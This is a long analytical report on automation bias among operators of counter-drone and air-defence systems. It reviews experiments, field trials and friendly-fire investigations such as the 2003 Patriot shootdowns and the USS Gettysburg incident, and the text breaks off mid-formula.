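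People also check less because they have an aid. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found that people doing a simulated medical search task inspected less of the image when they had an aid, and also when they were short of time. One participant in the luggage experiment with the window never searched a weapon-free bag while the aid was working. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, report that people choosing vehicles seemed to scrutinise information more closely when the program made no recommendation, but overall they chose faster and more accurately when it made one.

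Testers can check whether lack of time causes operators to approve wrong recommendations by presenting the same recommendations with more time. If operators then catch more of them, they were short of time, and the remedy is earlier detection or fewer decisions per person. If they don't, the cause is habit, misplaced trust or a lack of contrary evidence on the console. A console log would be more useful if it recorded which pictures the operator had opened and how much time remained. Even then, a quick approval may be a considered one, because the operator may have watched the track for 15 seconds before the recommendation appeared.

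Operators' sense of involvement is a poor substitute for such a test. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian cadets and officers decide on simulated drone strikes within 15 or 4 seconds, with and without AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, felt responsibility averaged 73 with the longer limit and 71 with the shorter one. Advice lowered it more, from 75 to 69. Salatino and colleagues don't report how often participants followed wrong advice, and the only effect they report on the decision to attack is the scenario's.

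### The 25-second and 5-second cases

None of these experiments used a counter-drone console, so applying them to the two cases is an inference. Twenty-five seconds should be enough for at least one real check, since people compared faces in 5 or 6 seconds and searched a bag in about the same time. An operator who had 25 seconds and approved a wrong recommendation therefore more likely skipped the check than lacked time for it.

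The margin is small, though. The participants choosing vehicles had one question to answer and the relevant information in front of them, whereas an operator approving a weapon has to judge the drone's identity, the timing and the choice of effector. An operator who spends 13 seconds establishing that the drone is hostile has 12 left to judge timing and effector, and 12 seconds is the limit at which Tatasciore and Loft's participants became worse at using the advice.

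Five seconds is less than the West Point cadets had for each aircraft, and the luggage searchers did clearly worse with that limit even though they had only one yes-or-no question and no other duties. An operator handling five drones in turn will probably have little independent evidence about any of them. According to the models, the operator should then follow good software, which means accepting nearly all of its wrong recommendations. In consent mode, the drone flies on if the operator hesitates. The luggage experiment similarly counted no answer in time as "no weapon", and the shorter limit raised missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points but false alarms by only 4.0.

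Dividing the time equally may also be the wrong approach. Suppose an operator has 25 seconds to check five recommendations, and a look at the camera reveals nothing unless it lasts 8 seconds. Five looks of 5 seconds would be useless, but the operator would have time for three looks of 8 seconds. If one recommendation is wrong and the operator chooses three tracks at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that the wrongly recommended track is among them. Looking first at a track that behaves differently from the others should improve those odds, because a friendly quadcopter flying home is unlikely to match the speed and course of four attackers.

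## Trials of counter-drone systems with operators at the console

Trials bring the sensors, software and operator together, often on a military range, so they could directly measure how often operators approve wrong recommendations. The laboratory experiments could only approximate this. Most published accounts of trials instead report mainly how quickly a system worked and how many drones it stopped.

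### The COURAGEOUS trials

*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (2026), by Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, describes how operators used products from several manufacturers. It draws largely on trials in COURAGEOUS and its successor, two EU-funded projects on testing counter-drone systems.

The paper describes an operator who watches a fused display and decides whether a detection is a bird, a friendly drone or something unknown. The operator also points the camera, checks databases, maintains the track when one sensor loses it, alerts other authorities and logs what happened. When a drone may be carrying explosives or flying into an airfield, all this may have to happen in "a few tens of seconds". That is similar to the 25-second case, except that the time must also cover detection and a call to whoever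 is authorised to act. Most EU countries reserve effectors for the military or specialised police, so a civilian operator's work usually ends with that call. The paper therefore deals with whether an object is a threat and does not discuss software that recommends an effector.

Doroftei and colleagues propose several measures for comparing interfaces, but an operator who confirmed every alert without looking would do at least as well on them as anyone else.

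| Measure | What it captures | Effect of confirming without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | Delay between an alert and the operator's acknowledgement | Same or better |
| Time to camera tracking | Delay between selecting a track and having a sensor on the target | None, if the operator never calls up the camera |
| Time to verification | Delay between an alert and a decision that the object is harmless or a threat | Much better |
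| False alarm rate | How well the interface and alert settings prevent overload | None |
| Continuity under load | How many tracks the interface can handle before it slows down | None |
| Completeness of evidence | Whether an alert comes with the picture, radio data and track history | None |

None of the measures depends on whether the operator's decision was right. Completeness of evidence comes closest to measuring the quality of the judgment, but it describes what is on the screen, not what the operator looked at.

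The paper reports that such measures separated good interfaces from bad ones, but it synthesizes observations and gives no times or error rates. It also keeps the systems anonymous to protect the trial participants. These omissions make some of its findings hard to interpret. For example, operators "second-guessed less" when the software gave a short reason for reclassifying an object, which is an improvement if the new classification was right and possibly automation bias if it was wrong. The paper also lists excessive verification as a cause of delay, along with slow sensors and distrust of automation.

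Operators in these trials almost certainly saw wrong alerts, because false alarms from birds and radar clutter are one of the paper's main concerns. The paper doesn't report how many the operators accepted. It recommends that dismissing an alert should automatically create a log entry explaining why, and that a timeline should record the actions of both system and operator. Such a log would give testers part of the data they need to calculate a wrong-approval rate. The paper doesn't explain how the software would know the operator's reason. If the operator had to type it in, rejecting an alert would take more effort than accepting one, giving hurried operators a reason to accept.

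### Live fire at Yuma

Several recent American tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in Arizona. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) reports that Anduril's claimed four kills in four attempts with Lattice came from a seven-day trial there. Anduril also says that it connected a sensor and an effector to the software within hours. In June 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its Sanctum command software, a radar and a missile launcher had destroyed a one-way attack drone, according to Air Force Times' *Lockheed's GRIZZLY C-UAS system downs attack drone in live-fire demo* (2026). The company took under 45 days to integrate and test the system.

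These numbers are small even as evidence of reliability, since a system that stopped only 47 per cent of drones would still stop four out of four about one time in twenty.

The U.S. Marine Corps describes the operator's role more clearly in its account of a test on 10 March 2026. The test used Anvil, Anduril's interceptor drone, which follows its target autonomously but needs a human command to intercept it. The operator gives this command through Lattice once the track is marked as hostile. This is consent mode, which Anduril didn't mention in its releases on its Army contracts. The Marine Corps doesn't say whether a person or the software marks the track as hostile. If the software does, the command to intercept may be a person's only chance to notice that the target is friendly.

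None of these three accounts mentions a wrong recommendation or an operator who rejected one. Such cases may have occurred, but the software has few chances to misidentify a drone in a live-fire test, because the organisers launch the target in order to shoot it down. The software could still recommend firing too early or using the wrong effector.

### Why counting kills rewards rubber-stamping

In the earlier calculation, operator A approves everything at once. Operator B spends about six seconds on each recommendation, rejects three in five wrong ones and also rejects 4 per cent of the right ones. If a trial sends 20 hostile drones, the software correctly recommends attacking each, and the effector works 90 per cent of the time, A stops 18 drones on average and B stops 17.3. A is also faster. B's checks can't help because the trial includes no wrong recommendations.

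If five friendly drones are also in the air and the software mistakes all of them for hostile ones, A brings down 4.5 of them on average and B brings down 1.8. If the scorers count every drone that falls, A's lead grows, with a total of 22.5 against B's 19.1. The benefit of B's checking appears only if the scorers count friendly losses separately.

If a buyer scores trials on speed and kills, companies have good reason to make approval as quick as possible, and crews training for the trials have good reason not to open the camera feed. Average approval time could fall from six seconds to two after a software update because the new display is easier to read or because operators have stopped reading it.

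Trials still need to measure kills and speed, because a careful operator may let armed drones through. But they also need cases in which the operator should reject the software's recommendation, such as an attack on a friendly quadcopter with a broken transponder, or the use of a jammer against a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. By the earlier estimate, about four such cases per operator would be enough.

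### Project Flytrap

Project Flytrap, a series of exercises led by the US Army's V Corps, comes closer to these conditions. *Defeating the swarm* (Elliott, 2026) describes Flytrap 5.0, held in Lithuania in April and May 2026. American and British soldiers tested more than 50 products, including radars, interceptors and electronic defences, against a live opposing force. Friendly and opposing drones flew in the same airspace, so software that confused the two would have produced wrong recommendations without anyone having to stage them.

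The exercise was also measured better than most demonstrations. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) reports that the exercise was the first to use the test standards of JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. An Army team combined instrument data with operators' comments. The systems it evaluated included IBCS-M, the programme for which the Army had chosen Lattice. Scher gives no results, and neither account says whether the software made wrong recommendations or whether anyone recorded rejections. The instruments may already have collected the data the Army needs to calculate wrong-approval rates.

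Operators' comments are a poor way to find wrong approvals. Soldiers can report that a menu is confusing or that the map is slow to update, but they can't report a wrong approval they never noticed. In DVIDS's *Flytrap 5.0 soldier feedback shaping counter-drone future*, Sergeant Connor Henrickson, an infantryman, called the technology "brand new" and said he felt ready to use it, but his comments don't show how he would handle a wrong recommendation.

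The equipment was new, which limits what even good data from this exercise could show. Soldiers in their first weeks with a system may check it closely because they don't yet trust it, or follow it because they can't yet judge for themselves. Either way, they may behave differently from a crew whose software has been right for months.

Flytrap's organisers seem open to finding faults. Major Jared Whitaker, who leads the project's technical assessment, told Elliott that "in some ways failure is still success", because manufacturers can correct problems before soldiers receive the product. Testers could treat operators' mistakes the same way. The next exercise, Flytrap 6.0, will involve a whole brigade and many more decisions, which should make rare errors easier to study.

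### Norwegian special forces with a shared drone map

In an earlier field trial, US Army majors Davis and Whittaker of the Naval Postgraduate School connected drone-detection sensors to map software that small teams can carry (*Integration of Situational Awareness Tools in the Fight Against Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2019). Norwegian naval special forces used the tools on reconnaissance missions, on a practice raid and at sea. The software marked drones as unknown or friendly, and the map could also show a "stale" icon for a drone the sensors no longer detected.

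The trial concerned warnings, and Davis and Whittaker list defeating drones as a subject for future research, so the soldiers seem to have had no effector recommendation to approve or reject. A stale icon is like a wrong recommendation in that a soldier who trusts it will look for a drone in the wrong place.

A portable sensor that picks up radio signals made a detection at 23 kilometres. A drone flying at 20 m/s needs about 19 minutes to cover that distance, so a crew would have time to call other units and ask whose drone it was. The sensor detects only drones that transmit.

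### Aids for laser operators

NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), a Navy centre, ran the closest thing to a controlled test of weapon advice with serving personnel. It tested a simulated aid for sailors who operate a high-energy laser. A laser has to heat one part of a drone until it fails, and the aid suggested which part to aim at. Twenty-six sailors took part, 10 in the laboratory and 16 remotely. With the aid, they responded faster, chose aimpoints more accurately and felt less stress.

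The aid may well have given some bad advice, because the team wanted to find out how accurate it had to be before sailors would trust it. The Navy's account doesn't include how often sailors accepted a bad aimpoint or rejected a good one. Tyler Ferro, who led the work, worried about both mistakes. He expected sailors who didn't trust the aid to "toss it aside", but he also wanted to keep them from depending on it in case it failed. The team measured time, trust, workload, usability and the rate of successful engagements, which address the first concern much better than the second. Ferro says that about 20 ways of looking at the results all showed the need for such aids. He helped build this one, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

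The team left the effect of unreasonable advice to later experiments. It also planned to test a "fast accept" option for the aid's high-confidence suggestions. This option would save time, but high stated confidence led students in the vehicle experiment to accept more wrong recommendations.

A bad aimpoint is also a fairly mild error. It may waste several seconds of laser time, while a wrong identification can lead a crew to destroy a friendly aircraft. Sailors who readily accept suggested aimpoints might be much more careful about approving an attack.

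Other work on lasers concentrates on producing the recommendation. *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms* (2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, trained a machine-learning program on simulated battles between a ship's laser and drone swarms to predict the best way to engage the drones. Taylor (2021), in *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Study*, examined strategies for using shipboard lasers against swarms. Such studies can show whether the advice would be good if a sailor followed it, but testing whether sailors would notice bad advice requires trials with sailors at a console.

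The Naval Postgraduate School and its partners have used AI to classify the target, estimate which way it is facing, choose the aimpoint and hold the beam there. According to Unmanned Airspace's *US Navy researchers automate drone defence with high energy lasers*, the operator would oversee the tracking system instead of carrying out these steps. The operator would then not approve each aimpoint, so approval records would cover aiming only if the operator intervened. Firing could still require the operator's consent.

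### A study that counted rejections

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated search-and-rescue task that shows how a trial could record information that counter-drone trials leave out. The researchers asked 28 people to find tornado survivors in Houston with four or eight simulated drones and then deliver supplies to them. Eleven participants had served in the military, and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators.

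The software recommended flight paths, and their quality changed every three minutes without warning. Good recommendations led straight to survivors who needed the supplies, while poor ones could take a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could click on a recommendation to see the path before deciding, or accept or reject the whole list without looking. If they accepted the list unseen, the software chose a path at random. It counted a recommendation as ignored after one minute.

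Hartzler and colleagues could distinguish people who checked before accepting from people who accepted without checking. Participants behaved more trustingly when they reported high trust, and a heavier workload led to worse rescue results. Checking was fairly easy, though, because a path through smoke was visible on the map. A friendly quadcopter with the wrong label may look exactly like a hostile one, so this task could overstate how well operators would catch errors at a counter-drone console.

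Cameras could provide the same information in a field trial. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 US soldiers who worked with armed drones and armed four-legged robots, or discussed them in a war game. The weapons were not counter-drone systems, but the methods would transfer. The researchers put body cameras and audio recorders on soldiers during exercises, held focus groups and watched how soldiers relied on the weapons in a virtual environment. Their questionnaire worked less well, because one group of questions whose answers varied together made little sense as a measure of trust, and some questions asked about two things at once.

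In focus groups and interviews, operators could explain why they approved a recommendation, which logs cannot record. The use of these discussions as public evidence is limited, though. Mezzacappa and colleagues held some of theirs in a classified space and had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information. People also tend to give tidier reasons afterward than they had at the time. Interviewers could reduce this problem by playing back the body-camera footage and console recording together and asking the operator what he or she was looking at just before pressing the button.

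## Investigations of mistaken and missed engagements

Investigations of real engagements involve crews who fired on their own side or failed to stop an attack, often while tired, badly briefed and working with faulty equipment. Investigators can question the crew, recover data and compare events with the orders in force. To show that automation bias contributed, they need to know what the software displayed or recommended, what contrary evidence the crew could have found in time, and whether the crew would have acted differently without the software. Researchers could test this last point in the 1992 engine-fire experiment because a comparison group used traditional checklists, but investigators of a real engagement have no comparison group.

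The Tower 22 and Texas cases below involve drones. The others involve Patriot and Aegis, larger systems that the US Army and Navy use against aircraft and missiles.

| Case | What the system showed | What the crew did | Time to decide | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Fired | Less than a minute, by one account | Possible in the crew, better supported in their training |
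| Patriot and a US F/A-18, 2003 | A wrongly classified aircraft | Approved the attack or did not stop it | Unclear | Possible |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A civilian aircraft climbing | Reported a descending military aircraft and fired | Unclear | Unsupported |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Took them for cruise missiles and fired | Unclear | Possible, as trust in faulty identification equipment |
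| Tower 22, 2024 | An unknown object | Did not assess it | Four minutes | Unsupported |
| El Paso and Fort Hancock, 2026 | Not public | Fired lasers at a balloon and a friendly drone | Not public | Unsupported |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

CSET explains that Patriot has separate settings for identifying a track and attacking it. Operators can classify a track as friendly, unknown or hostile themselves, or leave this to the system, which uses the track's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a "friend or foe" query. In semi-automatic engagement mode, a form of consent mode, the system ranks the threats and an operator fires. In automatic engagement mode, as in veto mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. A crew can therefore control every launch while the software alone classifies the targets.

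In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali al Salem airbase in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification query and got no answer. The track met all the classification criteria, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

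FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado probably failed to answer because its identification equipment had lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working normally. The battery also had no voice or data link to its battalion headquarters. The British board of inquiry believed this might have made it harder to receive one set of identification codes, according to the official summary reposted in a forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*.

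The software mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for one were very broad. They covered missiles from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and the Tornado's descent towards the airbase met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

How often a label is right can depend heavily on the classification criteria, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 objects near a battery are anti-radiation missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. Broad criteria that catch all 10 missiles but mislabel one friendly aircraft in 200 produce about 50 false labels, so a missile label is right about 17 per cent of the time. Tighter criteria that catch 9 of the missiles and mislabel one friendly aircraft in 5,000 produce about 2 false labels, so a missile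 label is right about 82 per cent of the time. The display would show the same symbol in both cases, so a crew that had never learned how often the label was wrong couldn't tell how far to trust it.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained operators, who were monitoring up to 50 tracks, had less than a minute to decide. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between classification and the Tornado's destruction. Both could be right if the crew spent part of the three minutes on the identification query or on other tracks. The missile's flight would account for only about 25 seconds of the difference, assuming it covered the 25 kilometres to the Tornado at an average of 1,000 metres a second.

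The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing. The crew couldn't have known this, and waiting might have killed them if the target had really been a missile. Patriot training also taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

These operators may not have shown automation bias. They checked the label against the missing reply, and the two agreed. They also followed the rules of engagement, which permitted the attack. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the immediate cause was that a battery misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. More experienced operators might have noticed that the object was descending towards a friendly airbase, but the crew may not have had time to work this out.

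There is better evidence that the Army as a whole trusted Patriot too much. CSET describes a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The reviewers found a series of human and machine failures and thought Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software didn't suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, and critics complained that training favoured rote drills over judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust.

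CSET concludes that all this biased operators towards trusting the system "without question". The rest of its description closely resembles the British board's words about training, so the two may not be independent findings. CSET also quotes a researcher who wrote that Patriot operators, "while nominally in control, exhibited automation bias". Another researcher argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

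Hawley, who wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot and other Army air defence systems for more than 35 years. CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank that published his account, attributes both shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". That description is compatible with automation bias but doesn't establish it as the only or main cause.

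The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. CSET counts three deaths in the two shootdowns, so one person died in the second. CSET also reports that in some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track. This is quite similar to an operator approving a wrong recommendation on a counter-drone console.

CSET doesn't say whether the F/A-18 was one of those cases. If it was, an operator made a commission error by approving the attack, though it would be unclear whether anything on the console contradicted the label. If Patriot was in automatic mode, nobody had to approve the attack, and the question is whether the crew could have recognised the mistake and stopped the launch in time.

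### USS Vincennes and a correct identification

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, according to CSET. The crew reported a military aircraft descending.

The crew of the Vincennes was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Operators who expect an attack may read an ambiguous report as confirmation of it, and the crew seems to have relied more on that expectation than on the data on the screen.

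CSET says only that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the correct information, which doesn't establish that they overrode the system. Overriding it would mean that the operators knew what Aegis showed and preferred their own view. If they misread the display or never took in the altitude, they didn't knowingly reject the system's advice, so the shootdown isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion.

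The case is still evidence against the idea that more human control would have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. The Navy gives people a larger role in identification than the Army does. Several trained sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. According to CSET, the crew would have known that the aircraft was civilian if it had followed Aegis.

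A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by CSET, also warned that the friend-or-foe system might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to a contact that didn't reply. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this advice without time to check would treat a friendly aircraft as an enemy if a faulty system kept it from replying.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

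Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit and survived. The second missile missed another jet by about 30 metres. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire on it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

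The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the team in the ship's combat information centre "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". These accounts do not mention Aegis recommending an attack or explain whether a person or the software labelled the jets unknown.

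The crew had reason to expect missiles. American aircraft had struck targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group that had been attacking ships, had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. The cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes and had operated with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

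Equipment that could have corrected this belief was unreliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports intermittent failures of the friend-or-foe system and of Link 16, the data network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launches, and the radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

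The watch in the combat information centre had just changed, and the new operators didn't know that the friend-or-foe system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper adds that "multiple data points" should have shown them that the jets were friendly. Marine Corps Times reports that the watch wrongly believed Link 16 and the identification system were working.

A crew that wrongly believes its identification system is working will read too much into a missing reply. Suppose the crew thinks an approaching aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and that when the system is working, 98 per cent of friendly aircraft answer it and hostile ones never do. A missing reply then raises the chance to about 85 per cent if the system is working, but leaves it at 10 per cent if the system is down. A crew that knew only that the system was down 30 per cent of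 the time should raise its estimate to about 26 per cent after a missing reply.

A crew that applied the first figure in the second situation would be relying on the equipment far more than its accuracy warranted. That could count as automation bias, although the equipment was an identification aid and did not recommend firing. Several watchstanders told investigators that the system failed often, so they had reason to be suspicious. But the operators on duty hadn't heard about the current fault, so poor communication was partly to blame for any trust they placed in it. Their expectation of an attack might have led them to the same mistake without the equipment.

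Even after the launches, people were slow to act on evidence that the target was friendly. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times. The War Zone reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

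The investigators held Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible. They concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited what he understood. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the shootdown.

Accounts of the inquiry differ on the role of equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the malfunctions. The War Zone provides better evidence by directly quoting the investigators, who list the deficient identification system and Link 16 among the circumstances of the decision. The Navy's brief summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists only a lack of joint training, "forceful backup on the cruiser" and cohesion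 in the strike group.

The repairs suggest that the software mattered too. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies, and another said the identification problem affected ships across the fleet. Crews on other ships could have treated silence as evidence in the same way without ever firing at a friendly aircraft.

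### Tower 22 and the missed drone

On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. Public explanations of how it got through changed twice.

The day after a drone killed US troops in Jordan, anonymous officials said that defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time and so not tried to shoot it down. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported that this account was preliminary. The following week, an initial military assessment indicated that US forces had probably not detected the drone because it flew low, according to Horton, Nakashima and Oakford in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. The assessment also found that the base had no air defence system able to shoot it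 down.

The Army's full investigation does not fully support either explanation. The Washington Post obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's account. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone finish a flight. A minute later, a screen signalled an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and a powerful surveillance camera stayed focused on the American drone. The attack drone struck at 5:35.

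The friendly drone occupied the crew's attention while the other one approached, but the crew apparently didn't confuse the two. Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Soldiers on watch told the investigators they hadn't seen the unidentified drone on their screens, and described two objects they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter.

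Automation bias is a poor explanation for the missed engagement. The equipment gave a signal, so this wasn't an omission error in the usual sense. The radars didn't classify objects as drones, and the account describes no software that advised the crew to ignore the track. If their statements are accurate, the soldiers themselves classified the track as a bird.

Four minutes is far longer than the 25 seconds in the earlier example. A drone flying at 50 m/s would cover 12 kilometres in four minutes. The crew could have turned the camera, asked other units about the object or ordered the base to take cover. A console that recommended effectors would have helped little, because the base had only electronic defences, which might not have stopped a drone flying a stored route. Ordering the base to take cover would not have required a weapon or certainty that the object was hostile.

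Investigators found several reasons why nobody gave approval. The crew was exhausted from 12-hour shifts. An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Roles were unclear, battle drills were inadequate, and a warning of a possible drone attack about 90 minutes earlier had led only to an instruction to stay vigilant. The Army later cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training.

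Senior commanders also contributed. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the regional headquarters, had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones. The base had also failed to get a radar better suited to detecting them. These decisions limited what the crew could do, and an inquiry confined to the last four minutes would have missed them.

### Lasers at El Paso and Fort Hancock

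In February 2026, American agencies fired counter-drone lasers at two harmless objects near the Mexican border within about two weeks. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) shot down one of them near El Paso, Texas, with a laser system on loan from the Army. CBP and its parent department first suggested that they had destroyed a Mexican cartel's drone. The object was a children's party balloon, according to Slayton (2026), in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*.

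On 26 February, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) calls the incident a case of mistaken identity. The agencies' joint statement described a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace and didn't say who owned it.

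These cases are the closest to ordinary counter-drone work but the least informative about the operators. The public accounts leave out what the displays showed, whether software classified the object or recommended the laser, and how long anyone had to decide. The crews may have followed a wrong recommendation, but someone could equally have misread a camera picture or acted correctly on false information from another unit, so there is no basis for attributing either shootdown to automation bias.

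As a remedy, the agencies promised "increased cooperation and communication", which points to a likely weakness. At Fort Hancock, a list of CBP flights or a call to the agency could have identified the drone. Better communication might have helped less with the balloon, which had no operator to call, but it should help with the separate problem of closing airspace. According to reports that Slayton cites, aviation authorities had halted flights near El Paso because CBP fired without consulting them.

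An organization can also record a wrong approval as a correct one. If nobody had identified the balloon's wreckage, the episode might have stayed on record as a successful defence against a cartel drone.

### Why accidents can't give a wrong-approval rate

Accident inquiries start with a failure, so they can't show how often operators prevent one. Suppose one force's software recommends attacking friendly aircraft 20 times during a war, and its operators reject 18 of those recommendations. Another force's software makes two such recommendations, and its operators approve both. Investigators would have two shootdowns to examine in each force, although operators wrongly approved 10 per cent of these recommendations in the first force and 100 per cent in the second.

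Research that relies on famous accidents can reveal ways in which operators and machines fail together, but it can't show whether those failures are typical, because it leaves out crews who noticed a wrong identification and held their fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence and autonomy, has this limitation because it builds its chapter on human operators around the Iran Air shootdown, the Patriot friendly-fire cases and the destruction of two other airliners, in 2014 and 2020.

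Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire, and Marine Corps Times doesn't report why. Someone may have recognised the aircraft, the calls to stop may finally have got through, or the jet may have moved out of danger before anyone decided whether to fire. Only the first explanation would be evidence of an operator using judgment to correct an identification.

Published records are also incomplete for the cases they cover. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions on Gettysburg, and the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500-page report on Tower 22. Testimony can fill some gaps, but it is less reliable than a recording of the display. At Tower 22, the soldiers remembered birds or distant objects, while the investigators concluded that the radar had picked up an unidentified aircraft. A second-by-second record of what the operators could see would help establish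 whether they overlooked the drone or misjudged it.

Hindsight makes contrary evidence look clearer than it was. Investigators can study all the clues that the Gettysburg jets were friendly together, but the commanding officer received them during an attack, mixed with wrong reports. The proper comparison is with what a competent crew would have done with the same information and time. That standard can excuse a fatal mistake, and it can also fault a careless approval that happened to be right.

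Institutions may also emphasise different parts of the same event. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown criticised Patriot's classification criteria, rules and training. A separate US Central Command report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, stressed that the operators had acted in "perceived self-defence, in accordance with existing procedures". The two findings are compatible, but someone who read only the American one could easily conclude that the shootdown was an unavoidable accident of war.

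## Experiments on interface designs that keep the operator judging

Unlike investigators of a real shootdown, experimenters can change a display, an approval procedure or a training course and count how many errors people then catch. Participants in these experiments looked at meal photographs, ran a simulated spacecraft or watched videos of search drones, among other tasks. The seconds each design would take on a counter-drone console are therefore estimates, mostly for the earlier example of a drone that leaves the operator 25 seconds.

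### What happens if the operator does nothing

Consent mode and veto mode can use the same screen. They differ only when the operator doesn't answer in time, in which case veto mode carries out the recommendation and consent mode doesn't. Veto mode saves the seconds it takes to approve correct recommendations, but the operator has to notice a wrong one and stop it before the timer runs out.

Operators find it hard to keep judging when several things happen at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied how well people understand what autonomous drones are doing. They showed 90-second videos of simulated search missions to 78 online workers and to seven people with drone experience. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven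 experienced viewers believed the drone. When a single drone reported something, more than 80 per cent of the online workers checked its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported at the same time, only about 20 per cent said they had looked at both videos.

The viewers couldn't stop a drone, and no version of the study had drones that waited for approval, so it can't show that consent mode would have done better. Many online workers complained that objects in the video of the false sighting were hard to recognise, and some probably accepted the sighting because they couldn't see well enough to disagree. Still, a veto protects against a mistake only if somebody is looking at that track, and few viewers managed to look at two.

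The better default depends on how likely the software is to be right. Suppose the operator runs out of time on a track that the software has called hostile, and such labels are right with probability p. Engaging does less expected harm than holding fire if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

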